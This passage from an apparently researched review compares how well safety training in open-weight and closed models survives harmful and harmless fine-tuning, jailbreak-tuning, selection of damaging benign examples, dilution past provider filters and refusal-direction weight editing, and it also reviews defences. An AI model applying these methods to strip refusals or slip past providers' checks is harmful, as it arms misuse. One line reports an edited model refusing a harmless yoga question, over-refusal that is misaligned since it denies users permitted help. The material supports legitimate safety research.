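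The attack evidently changed how Gemma 3 12B judged requests as well as how it answered them. Before fine-tuning, the model gave 100 harmful requests an average harmfulness rating of 7.97 on a scale from 0 to 9. After fine-tuning on one request, the average was 5.96, and 93 of the 100 requests had a lower rating than before. The experiment covered only this model.

In its summary of the study, Microsoft says that current safety training reduces harmful answers in many real deployments. The table supports this for unmodified models. Before fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 2 9B fulfilled few harmful requests, whereas the DeepSeek models fulfilled more than half. But fulfilling few harmful requests at release gave little protection against this attack, as gpt-oss-20b shows.

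### Reasoning models

One change between generations is that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, became common in 2025. Ministral 3 comes in ordinary and reasoning versions of the same sizes, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

The reasoning versions were less safe at release. The 14-billion-parameter reasoning model fulfilled 75.9% of Sorry-Bench requests before fine-tuning, compared with 30.2% for the ordinary version. Yet after fine-tuning, the reasoning versions had lower StrongREJECT scores at both sizes and with both sets of training requests.

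These results are not good evidence that reasoning makes safety training more durable, because the test procedure probably suited the reasoning model badly. The unmodified 8-billion-parameter reasoning model scored only 35.3% on school mathematics, while the ordinary version scored 85.1%, and a model designed to reason should not do that much worse. The same problem could have lowered the quality of its harmful answers and therefore its StrongREJECT score.

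### Successive releases of Gemma and Qwen

The 15 models that Russinovich and colleagues fine-tuned include three pairs of older and newer releases, though the study did not set out to compare generations. For each pair, the next table gives the share of initially unfulfilled Sorry-Bench requests that remained unfulfilled after fine-tuning. The calculation assumes that any request a model did not fulfil after fine-tuning was also unfulfilled before it.

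| Older and newer model | After one request | After larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 3 12B | 18%, 38% | 2%, 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen3 8B | 13%, 8% | 8%, 5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen3 14B | 16%, 6% | 18%, 27% |

On this measure, safety training looks harder to remove from Gemma 3 than from Gemma 2. Gemma 3 also left more of all 450 requests unfulfilled, at 24% against 16% after training on one request, and 10% against 2% after training on the larger set. Gemma 3 declined fewer requests before fine-tuning. If those were the most clearly harmful ones, it might have kept declining a larger share of them even with equally fragile safety training, but that selection effect alone can't explain why it left more of the full 450 unfulfilled.

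On StrongREJECT, by contrast, Gemma 3 scored higher than Gemma 2 after both kinds of fine-tuning, by 0.09 after one request and 0.15 after the larger set. Gemma 3 may have declined more often but given more useful answers when it complied. It is also a third larger than Gemma 2 9B, which could have improved its answers.

Gemma 3 was also slightly less harmful after fine-tuning on the study's other three benchmarks, as it was on Sorry-Bench. These results add less support than three independent measurements would, because all three benchmarks use the same unreliable judge model. After a competing attack damaged a copy of Qwen3 8B so badly that it scored below 0.01 on StrongREJECT, the judge still rated about 80% of its answers on each of the three benchmarks as harmful.

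For Qwen, safety training looks, if anything, easier to remove from the newer release. The newer model was more harmful after fine-tuning in 17 of 20 comparisons, which cover two pairs of models, five benchmarks and two sets of training requests. Many of the differences are only a few points, and the researchers report a single score for each combination, so chance could explain some of them. The comparisons are also far from independent, since they involve only four original models.

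The fine-tuning also differed somewhat within each pair. Russinovich and colleagues adjusted some settings for each model family and stopped training early based on the judge's scores. This is fairer than using the same settings for every model, but settings chosen for a whole family may suit one generation better than another.

These pairs provide weak evidence of a modest improvement in Gemma and none in Qwen, and they cover only one step in each series. Neither this study nor TamperBench includes Llama 4 or Qwen3.5, so neither tests the later steps in those series.

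### Larger models learn harmful behaviour faster

Newer open-weight models are often larger than the ones they replace, so an effect of size could easily be mistaken for an effect of release date. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) ran the most systematic test of size in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, fine-tuning 24 open-weight models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

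In the experiment on safety training, each dataset contained 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful and the rest were extracts from books. This imitates a customer who hides harmful data from a provider's filters. The researchers tested each model on 50 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning and measured the change in its StrongREJECT score.

They then estimated the effect of size with a regression that can be written as

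ΔH = αₛ + γᵣ + β log N,

where ΔH is the increase in harmfulness and N is the number of parameters. The term αₛ is a separate constant for each model series, and γᵣ is a constant for each proportion of harmful data. A positive β means that, within a series, larger models became more harmful.

After five passes through the data, β was 0.063 (standard error 0.020). If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such regressions, a model with ten times as many parameters gained about 0.15 more on the harmfulness scale. After one pass, β was already 0.037 (standard error 0.017).

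The study's data could also be used to compare generations, because its models include Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, the first two generations of Gemma, and Qwen 1.5 and Qwen 2, all fine-tuned with the same settings. But Bowen and colleagues wanted to isolate the effect of size, so they gave every series its own constant in the regression. Those constants absorb any average difference between series, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, so the regression can't show whether the newer series were more resistant.

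### The exception of Gemma 2

Within Gemma 2, larger models learned less harmful behaviour than smaller ones. Bowen and colleagues noticed this only after looking at the results, and the lowest of eight series estimates is likely to look more unusual than it really is. They corrected for this by pulling the estimate for each series towards the overall average. The corrected slope for Gemma 2 was still negative, at −0.063, with a 96% probability that the true slope was below zero. A second correction, based on different assumptions, also gave a negative slope.

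The smallest Gemma 2 model, with 2 billion parameters, was more vulnerable than models of similar size from other series. That alone would tilt the line downwards, even if the larger Gemma 2 models did not have unusually durable safety training. The researchers also suggest that distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one, might be responsible. They tested neither explanation.

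Gemma 2 9B's results are inconsistent in the later Microsoft study too. After fine-tuning on the larger set, it had the lowest StrongREJECT score of the 15 models, at 0.42, but also the highest Sorry-Bench score, at 98.2%. It had almost entirely stopped refusing requests, so the low StrongREJECT score is weak evidence that its safety training lasted.

### Why size might matter

These results may reflect larger models learning everything faster. Earlier research found that larger language models need fewer examples to reach the same performance. Bowen and colleagues raise this explanation and say that their experiments can't separate it from the possibility that safety training is easier to remove from larger models. They propose testing whether size has a stronger effect on learning harmful behaviour than on learning harmless behaviour.

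Their other two experiments partly test the explanation that larger models simply learn faster. One trained the models on a small number of politically biased articles, and the other trained them to write insecure code when the prompt named a certain year. Larger models also learned the political bias faster, and the code results leaned the same way but weren't statistically significant. Neither task mainly involves overcoming refusals, so the results fit that explanation. They don't settle the question, because none of the three experiments measured how fast the models learned something harmless.

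The scoring may also exaggerate the effect of size. StrongREJECT gives higher scores to specific and convincing answers, which larger models are better at writing. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the base versions of Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B had average harmfulness scores of 0.76 and 0.84 after malicious attacks. Their refusal rates were nearly the same, at 12% and 10%, so the smaller model scored lower mainly because it gave worse answers. Subtracting each model's score from before fine-tuning, as Bowen and colleagues did, would not remove this difference, because a model that refuses gets a low score however well it could have answered.

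The Microsoft results also include five pairs of models from the same release and of the same type, one with 7 or 8 billion parameters and the other with 14 billion. After training on one request, the larger model had the higher StrongREJECT score in all five pairs, by 0.03 to 0.12. After training on the larger set of requests, the smaller model scored higher in four of the five. This would be expected if larger models learn more from very little data and smaller ones catch up when given more. Five pairs are too few for much confidence, but the pattern is hard to explain by answer quality alone, which should have favoured the larger models both times.

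Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Wan and colleagues that produced mixed results with smaller models. After training on corrupted examples, a model with 770 million parameters mislabeled 40% of negative documents as positive, while versions with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters mislabeled nearly 100%. A second test tried to make the models produce useless output, and the largest version was the least affected.

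Hossain and colleagues also ran a small number of attacks on larger models. After LoRA fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness score of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for the corresponding 8-billion-parameter models. After jailbreak-tuning, the two Qwen3 models scored almost the same, with 0.88 for the larger and 0.89 for the smaller. The larger models had 30 search trials instead of 40, which would tend to lower their worst-case scores slightly, so the difference in trials does not explain why they scored higher in two of the three comparisons.

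Whatever the reason, an attacker with a fixed dataset would generally have done at least as well with the larger of these models, although training them takes more computing power. A comparison between generations therefore needs models of similar size, or the newer one may look more vulnerable only because it is bigger. Qwen2.5 14B and Qwen3 14B are closely matched in size, while Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 12B are only roughly matched. None of the three studies fine-tuned an open-weight model with more than 72 billion parameters, so they did not test gpt-oss-120b or anything larger.

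## Safety lost through fine-tuning on harmless data

Most people who fine-tune a chat model want it to do a task such as writing database queries or answering medical questions, and any damage to its safety training is accidental. Newer models could become more resistant to this accidental damage without becoming any harder to attack deliberately. For example, a model might still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning on thousands of customer-service transcripts, which don't directly train it against refusing, but stop refusing after fine-tuning on a hundred examples of compliance with harmful requests.

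Accidental loss is usually partial. Everyday data did far less damage than harmful examples in both Qi and colleagues' and Hossain and colleagues' experiments.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Every training example has a gradient, which records how strongly and in which direction the example pushes each weight. Let gᵤ be the gradient of a harmless example and gₛ the gradient of an example in which the model refuses a harmful request. After one small training step of size η on the harmless example, the loss on the refusal changes by approximately

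−η (gₛ · gᵤ).

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the product in brackets is positive, so the loss falls and the refusal becomes more likely. The refusal becomes less likely if they point in opposing directions, whatever the topic of the harmless example.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared these gradients while training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school mathematics and on database queries. The gradients often opposed each other, though not at every step. The safety gradient was also concentrated in fewer directions, with ten accounting for 85% of it in Llama, compared with 45% of the mathematics gradient and 35% of the code gradient. Training on an ordinary task changes the weights in many directions at once, so some of that change is likely to be along the few directions that matter for refusal.

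Each fine-tuning step does little damage, but the damage accumulates. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each of three models answered before and after fine-tuning on each task. A pass is one run through the whole dataset.

| Model | Before | Maths, 5 passes | Maths, 20 passes | Code, 5 passes | Code, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.5% | 7.6% | 14.5% | 28.5% | 45.0% |
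| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.3 | 23.6% | 29.4% | 42.0% | 34.5% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.1% | 14.5% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 52.8% |

The paper reports 27.0% in one place and 21.8% in another for Qwen2.5 after five passes on code. The code dataset was roughly ten times as large as the mathematics dataset, so the greater loss of safety after training on code may come mostly from the amount of training rather than from the code itself.

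Some harmless examples weaken safety training much more than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, drew three sets of 3,000 examples from Dolly, one of the instruction collections that Qi and colleagues used. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 3.2% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. It answered 15.1% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 9.8% after training on a random set and 4.9% after training on examples from the middle of the range. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4%, 12.7% and 5.8%, in the same order.

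The examples with large gradients mostly came from tasks with short answers, such as classification. The dataset gives a word or two where the chat model would have written a paragraph, so training has to change the model a lot. Training on these examples also teaches the model to answer immediately. A refusal has to start in the first few words, which is probably why the model refuses less often after this training.

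Bach and colleagues favour a somewhat different explanation, that these examples pull the model back towards its base model. Training on them left the models' predictions only slightly closer to the base model's than training on the random set did. The two explanations are compatible, since a base model does not tend to reply at length either.

### Choosing the most damaging examples

If a few examples cause most of the safety loss, someone could select them deliberately. He, Xia and Henderson tried this in *What's in Your "Safe" Data?* (2024). They ranked harmless examples by how closely they resembled known harmful ones and how little they resembled safe ones, comparing either the model's internal representations or the gradients.

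In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for outliers without using the reference examples. Outliers are examples that have an unusually large effect on the model's weights. Over 90% of the first selection had very short answers. A model trained on short answers complied with harmful requests, but too briefly to help an attacker much. One such model, asked to recommend an addictive medicine, replied with a single word. The researchers then adjusted the selection to include longer answers.

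The tests of Llama-2-7B-Chat used Qi and colleagues' harmful requests and five-point scale. The model averaged 1.18 before fine-tuning and 3.55 after fine-tuning on openly harmful examples. The table gives the model's average after fine-tuning on harmless data from Alpaca or Dolly.

| Fine-tuning data | From Alpaca | From Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random examples | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
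| 100 examples chosen by He and colleagues' method | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| 100 examples chosen by Guan and colleagues' method | 3.47 | 3.71 |

A hundred well-chosen harmless examples weakened the model's safety training about as much as harmful ones did, while a hundred random examples had almost no effect. The full datasets also contained the chosen examples, so the rest of the data must have diluted most of their effect. A customer's risk therefore depends a good deal on the kind of data in the dataset. Training a model to label support tickets with one word is probably riskier than training it on long conversations.

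The attack made the model worse at ordinary conversation, with its MT-Bench score falling from 5.40 to 3.85 or 3.48 out of 10. But training on random examples lowered the score even further, so most of the loss seems to come from using a tiny dataset.

Examples that Guan and colleagues selected using Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened the refusals of larger Llama 2 models and of Llama 3, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral models. So the problem is not limited to Llama 2, though none of these models is newer than 2024. Two widely used moderation tools flagged far fewer of the selected examples than of ordinary harmful data. Qi and colleagues had already shown, with ten identity-changing conversations, that harmless-looking data written to weaken safety training can do much more damage than everyday data.

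### Safety training added later

A company other than the original developer may add safety training to an open-weight model that lacks it, or restore safety training that an earlier customisation removed. An experiment in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) suggests that safety training added this way can be very fragile.

The researchers edited the weights of Llama 3 8B Instruct to remove its refusals, then trained the edited model to be harmless again, using probes as the training signal. Probes are small classifiers that detect harmful content in a model's internal activity. The researchers fine-tuned four of the resulting models, along with the original Llama 3 8B Instruct, on 400 conversations, varying the share that were harmful from none to all. They ran each fine-tuning attack with three random seeds and used StrongREJECT to score the models'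 answers to 40 harmful requests.

After fine-tuning on data with no harmful conversations, one probe-trained model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.83 and another's from 0.08 to 0.91. The original Llama 3 8B Instruct's score rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. When at least 20% of the conversations were harmful, every model scored between 0.66 and 0.87, and Meta's safety training gave no advantage. At 20%, the original model scored 0.86 and the best probe-trained model scored 0.66.

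The edited model had scored 0.76 before any probe training, under a slightly different judge, so fine-tuning on harmless conversations seems to have removed everything that the probe training added. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that the added safety was a small update to a model that no longer refused, and that further training overrode it.

How these models avoided harm may also matter. In the main versions, explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful requests. The models more often reinterpreted the request, such as by treating a question about a bomb as a request for a recipe, or produced disrupted text. Training on 400 coherent, helpful conversations would discourage both behaviors but would not directly discourage plain refusals.

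The same models had done well against weight editing. The edit raised the original Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from 0.09 to 0.76, but it changed the scores by at most 0.07 for the versions whose probes the researchers had kept updating. Which safety training looks more durable therefore depends on how someone tries to remove it.

A developer's own safety training may well withstand harmless fine-tuning much better than safety training added later, but this comparison was uneven. The added training was a brief LoRA run, presumably far smaller than Meta's, and a larger effort might have lasted. The test was also fairly mild for Llama 3. Its harmless conversations came from Magpie, a collection generated by prompting chat models, so they may have been close to what Llama 3 would have written anyway. Fine-tuning on such text changes a model little. Anyone who adds a small amount of safety training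 should still test the model again after every later round of fine-tuning, even if the data is harmless.

### Remedies during fine-tuning

The oldest remedy is to mix refusals into the customer's data. Guan and colleagues found that adding as few as five safety examples reduced the harm from their selected data. Adding further explicit refusals kept lowering the harmfulness score, but further examples with neutral answers sometimes raised it slightly.

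Mixing safety data into the fine-tuning data slows the loss of safety but doesn't stop it. Zhang and colleagues found that after 20 passes over the code data, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 45.0% of harmful requests with no protection and 38.5% with simple mixing. The rate was 25.0% with the best of the four methods they compared, which treats the first tokens of an answer differently from the rest. The right amount of safety data also differed between tasks, so a provider can't use one proportion for all customers.

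Safety examples work better when they resemble the customer's data. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, fine-tuned on mathematics problems with 10% harmful examples mixed in and varied the safety data. As the safety data became more similar to the fine-tuning data, the attack success rate fell from 68.8% to 11.4%. It rose to 16.6% when the safety examples were nearly all alike and covered too few kinds of harm. The benefit could be smaller for a purely harmless dataset, since these results come from partly harmful data.

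A provider can also leave out the most damaging examples. Bach and colleagues use much the same signal as Guan and colleagues, but to protect the model. At each step they skip the examples that would change the weights most and train on those near the middle of the range. They tested this by fine-tuning three models on four harmless datasets in turn, covering general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests the models answered, averaged over the four stages and three seeds.

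| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Random selection | Middle-gradient selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.2% | 31.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% | 31.1% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 16.6% | 11.8% | 6.0% |

Random selection helped less, so the gain does not come only from training on fewer examples. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, average task performance was about the same for Llama and somewhat better for both Qwen models. The method requires 51% more computation, which could make it impractical for very large models.

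Zhang and colleagues instead change the updates themselves. At each step, their method computes the gradient of a single example of refusal and checks whether the customer's data pushes against it. If so, the method removes the conflicting part:

G = Gᵤ − U Uᵀ Gᵤ,

where Gᵤ is the update that the customer's data calls for and the columns of U are the main safety directions. What remains has no component along those directions. On the code data, this lowered Llama-3.1's rate of harmful answers from 28.5% to 0.0%, while its score on the coding task fell only from 98.3% to 98.0%. Across all three models and both tasks, protection never cost more than half a percentage point on the task. The researchers describe the extra computation as marginal, and their own formula, taken literally, puts it at around 16%.

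Those results look almost too good, since Mistral answered 23.6% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning and only 1.8% after protected training on mathematics. Removing the harmful parts of an update should preserve safety, so such a large improvement is odd. One possible reason is that the method keeps any update that happens to favour refusal, and these could add up. Another group needs to replicate the finding before a provider relies on it.

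These remedies work only if whoever runs the fine-tuning applies them. They suit a provider that trains models for customers, or a company adapting an open-weight model in good faith, but an attacker with the weights can skip them. They also change the fine-tuning procedure, not the original model, so if customers' models lose less safety in 2026 than in 2023, better procedures could be the whole reason.

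### Whether accidental loss has shrunk

None of these experiments fine-tuned both a Llama 2 model and a 2025 model on the same harmless data, and results from separate papers show no clear trend. In Qi and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on Dolly raised Llama-2-7b-Chat's rate of harmful answers by 11.5 percentage points. In Bach and colleagues' test, fine-tuning on a random fifth of Dolly raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate by 6.6 points. But the two groups used different requests and amounts of training, and fine-tuning on Zhang and colleagues' code data raised the Llama 3.1 model's rate by 27 points.

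Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B were fine-tuned on the same sequence of harmless datasets. Afterward, the newer Qwen3-4B answered 16.6% of harmful requests, compared with 36.7% for Qwen2.5-7B. Slower change overall can't alone explain this difference, because Qwen3-4B's largest single drop on the ordinary tasks during the same training was 32.5 points, compared with 11.8 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Qwen3-4B is also a little over half the size of the other model, and larger models tend to lose their safety training faster. But if the size effect that Bowen and colleagues measured with partly harmful data applies here, it would account for only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, far less than the gap between the two models. Some of the rest could be because Qwen3-4B was safer before fine-tuning, since 16.6% and 36.7% are rates after fine-tuning, not increases. This seems unlikely to be the main reason, because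 the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 answered more harmful requests at release than Qwen2.5 7B in Russinovich and colleagues' tests.

In Qwen, accidental loss of safety training may therefore have shrunk while deliberate removal got no harder, since fine-tuning on harmful requests removed safety training from Qwen3 more easily, if anything, than from Qwen2.5. This comparison uses only one pair of mismatched models, so it is weak evidence for any claim about a generation. There was no comparable sign of improvement in Llama, and none of these experiments measured accidental loss in a model released in 2026.

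## Closed models offered through fine-tuning services

Outside researchers can fine-tune a closed model only through a fine-tuning service, whose provider may reject the training data, or test the finished model and disable it. An attack's chance of success is therefore

P(provider accepts the data) × P(training removes the refusals) × P(provider releases the result),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Only the middle term concerns the model's own resistance. Suppose a provider rejects 95 of every 100 harmful datasets, releases every model it trains, and the model loses its refusals whenever training goes ahead. Attacks then succeed 5% of the time. They would succeed just as often against a model with no filters whose safety training survived 95 attacks in 100.

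Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned four OpenAI models on data with a small share of harmful examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 became moderately harmful. The researchers could not score GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, because OpenAI tested them after fine-tuning, detected harmful behaviour and disabled them. The attack produced usable models only from the older two, which had no such check, even though fine-tuning had made the newer two harmful as well. After simple changes to the data, the researchers got a version of GPT-4o that answered nearly any harmful request.

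When the researchers trained the models on politically slanted articles, OpenAI's check blocked the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini but let through the fine-tuned GPT-4o, which had learned a significant bias.

### FAR.AI's tests in 2025

FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute in California, ran the broadest outside tests of these services. *Illusory Safety* (Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, February 2025) covered the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google let customers fine-tune at the time, which were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It also covered an open-weight model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had retrained on answers from its R1 reasoning model.

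Before fine-tuning, the four models refused almost every harmful request, and Gemini had the highest harmfulness score, at 6%. After fine-tuning, all four scored above 80% and rarely refused. The attack was a form of jailbreak-tuning, which Hossain and colleagues later found to be the most effective method on most of the open-weight models they tested.

The four models reached similar final scores after training on different amounts of harmful data, so the scores don't show that the models were equally easy to break. Gemini's training data contained 5,000 harmful examples, the DeepSeek model's 1,500, and GPT-4o's and Claude's 100 each. High scores can also be misleading. One version of the DeepSeek model scored over 93%, but when the researchers read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning and the answers were much worse. They reported a lower-scoring version instead, after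 checking that it typically gave detailed answers.

No topic seemed fully protected from the attack. Even the request that the DeepSeek model refused most often got an answer seven times across more than 30 variants of the attack, and the researchers report similar behavior in the other models.

The full study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), followed in July. It thoroughly tested seven closed models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the mini versions of both, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku. Because of the cost, it ran only some of the attacks on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The main experiments used 100 harmful examples per model and scored answers to 60 harmful requests with StrongREJECT. A fine-tuning job cost about $50 on average.

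The strongest type of jailbreak-tuning scored 0.8 or more, close to the top of the scale, on models from all three companies. For GPT-4.1, then OpenAI's newest fine-tunable model, the whole process took less than an hour, including ten minutes of a researcher's time.

Three of the four OpenAI models also scored about as well on 570 MMLU questions after jailbreak-tuning as before, while GPT-4.1 mini scored worse after every kind of fine-tuning. These results are only indirect evidence of what an attacker gains, because StrongREJECT doesn't check whether answers are correct and MMLU contains no harmful tasks.

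How resistant a model looked depended heavily on the attack. Training on plain harmful examples gave GPT-4o a score of about 0.35, which alone would suggest it was fairly durable, but a minor change to the wording of the training prompts doubled the score to 0.7 or more.

### When filters make a model look stronger

According to Murphy and colleagues, the 2023 attacks by Qi and colleagues and by Pelrine and colleagues no longer work against current services, because the providers' checks have improved. Someone who repeated those attacks on a newer GPT model might credit their failure to the model's safety training rather than the provider's checks.

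Filters can distort results even when an attack gets past them, because they force the attacker to dilute the harmful examples with harmless ones. For example, in 2023, Zhan and colleagues needed only about 30 undiluted harmful examples to remove most of GPT-4's refusals. In one of the 2025 experiments, 0.5% of GPT-4's training examples were harmful, which would be 25 of the study's usual 5,000. After plain fine-tuning on this mixture, GPT-4 still refused 88% to 95% of harmful requests, depending on how long the training ran.

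The two groups used different requests and scoring, but most of the gap between their results is more likely due to dilution than to OpenAI having made GPT-4 much more robust. Other forms of the attack, with the same share of harmful examples, cut GPT-4's refusal rate to as little as 26%.

OpenAI and Amazon Bedrock, the service through which customers tune Claude, screened training data for harmful content, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Bedrock rejected the harmless text that the researchers used as padding elsewhere, so they used different padding for Claude. In a side experiment on four OpenAI and Google models, the choice of padding affected how harmful the tuned model became, though not always in the same direction. Bedrock also blocked the Claude runs that used plain harmful examples, so Claude has no score under this simplest attack because of Amazon's filter, not because the model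 resisted.

Murphy and colleagues warn that their Vertex AI results may not hold for the same model on Google's separate Gemini API, where safety behaviour differs substantially.

A provider could also block harmful answers after training. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped their attacks on all three closed models, though probably not more sophisticated attacks. Such a filter would protect the public without making the safety training harder to remove. Researchers have also found limits to checking training data one example at a time.

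### Whether newer closed models are more vulnerable

*Jailbreak-Tuning* states that "in several cases more recent models appear *more* vulnerable", and its abstract describes this as a tendency among recent models. The text supports the claim for only one pair of models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

That pair is a fairly good comparison, because Google did not screen the data and the researchers could train both models in the same way. They trained each model once on data with a small share of harmful examples and once on entirely harmful data. The older model's harmfulness score was around 50 percentage points higher with the entirely harmful data, while the newer model's was only 10 to 20 points higher. Murphy and colleagues attribute the smaller increase to the newer model's greater susceptibility. A few harmful examples had already brought it close to the maximum score, whereas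 the older model learned more slowly and needed more.

The two models differed mainly in how much harmful data it took to weaken their safety training. An attacker with plenty of data could severely weaken it in either model. Because the service accepted entirely harmful datasets, the older model's slower learning offered little protection in practice.

The newer model's safety training may have been easier to remove, but the difference has other possible explanations. The model may learn everything faster, as larger models tend to, though Google has not published the size of either model. It may also have been less safe before fine-tuning. When the researchers tried several strong jailbreak prompts without fine-tuning, Gemini 2.0 Flash was apparently the least resistant model, with scores of up to nearly 0.6, while all the others stayed below 0.5. The study's confidence intervals reflect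 variation between test requests, not between repeated training runs, so they don't show whether the difference would recur if the models were fine-tuned again.

The researchers also tested GPT-4o against GPT-4.1, and GPT-4o mini against GPT-4.1 mini, but based no argument on either comparison. Under the strongest attack, most scores were so close to the maximum that a newer model had little room to do worse. Scores differed more between models under the weaker attacks, and the researchers could not explain those differences. The tests of GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were too incomplete to support another comparison between generations.

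One well-documented pair of models from one company is weak evidence that newer models are more vulnerable. The study is better evidence against a large improvement, because the safety training of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both released in 2025, did not withstand fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

Better defences against jailbreak prompts might eventually help protect against fine-tuning too. Murphy and colleagues found that the jailbreaks that worked best as prompts also tended to do the most damage when used as fine-tuning data. They caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well without fine-tuning. The correlation is also across different jailbreaks on the same model, so it can't show that a model that resists jailbreak prompts will also resist fine-tuning.

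### Which models customers can fine-tune

Providers often don't offer their best models for fine-tuning. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, listed each company's fine-tuning offers alongside the leading model it assessed from that company. The last column gives the status of those offers in 2026, according to OpenAI, Google Cloud and AWS.

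| Company | Leading model assessed | Open to fine-tuning, November 2025 | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini | Closed to new customers and due to end |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite, 2.0 Flash, 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash appears in a sample job |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon Bedrock | Still only Claude 3 Haiku |

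The institute listed no fine-tuning offer for two other closed models, xAI's Grok-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. So in late 2025, Google was the only one of these companies that let customers fine-tune its leading closed model.

OpenAI's fine-tuning service shrank further in 2026. Since July 2, customers who have not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days cannot start new fine-tuning jobs, according to OpenAI's closure notice. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for o4-mini, GPT-4.1 nano and their fine-tuned versions. That leaves mainly GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, until they retire in January.

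OpenAI has not opened GPT-5 to ordinary fine-tuning customers, although Microsoft has offered a private preview. In April 2026, a reply in *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, pointed out that OpenAI's public documentation listed no GPT-5 models for fine-tuning. Unless that changes before OpenAI withdraws the original GPT-5 from its API on December 11, 2026, ordinary customers will never have been able to fine-tune that model through OpenAI. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, but not for fine-tuning.

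These closures make it harder to remove safety training from OpenAI's newer models, but only because customers cannot fine-tune them. They are not evidence of whether the safety training itself would survive fine-tuning. FAR.AI has tested closed models only up to GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, so its results are not direct evidence about the leading closed models of 2026. Outsiders cannot run the same tests on the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic because no public service lets them fine-tune those models.

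Google is the partial exception, because a researcher could repeat the Flash comparison with Gemini 3.5 Flash if Vertex AI still accepts the same kinds of data. That would probably be the most informative test an outsider could run on a recent closed model.

OpenAI also plans to shut down the older models in the comparison, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, along with their fine-tuned versions, on the same October date as o4-mini. After that, outsiders won't be able to use OpenAI's service to run modern attacks on the models from the 2023 experiments, so the figures already published will be the only baseline.

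The developers can still test all their own models, including unreleased ones. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues urged them to evaluate every fine-tunable model both before and after adding safety measures. Testing a version without those measures, often called helpful-only, shows what an attacker could do once the refusals were gone, but not how much training it would take to remove them. To measure that, a developer would have to run the same fine-tuning attack on successive releases with its filters switched off.

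## Direct editing of weights in older and newer releases

Young made the most direct comparison so far between older and newer releases, using weight editing to suppress refusals without fine-tuning. After the same editing procedure, some newer models kept far more refusals than their predecessors, while others kept about as many or fewer.

### How one direction can govern refusal

As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across that list, and it can be strong or weak in a given set of activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues looked for a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones in 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 series, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they averaged the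 activations over each kind of request and subtracted one average from the other.

If r is the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and x is a list of activations, then removing the direction gives

x′ = x − (r · x) r.

For example, with two numbers per list, let r be (0.6, 0.8) and x be (5, 5). The product r · x is 7, so x′ is (5 − 4.2, 5 − 5.6), or (0.8, −0.6), which contains none of the pattern.

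Removing the direction made the models stop refusing most harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore largely controlled refusal in these models.

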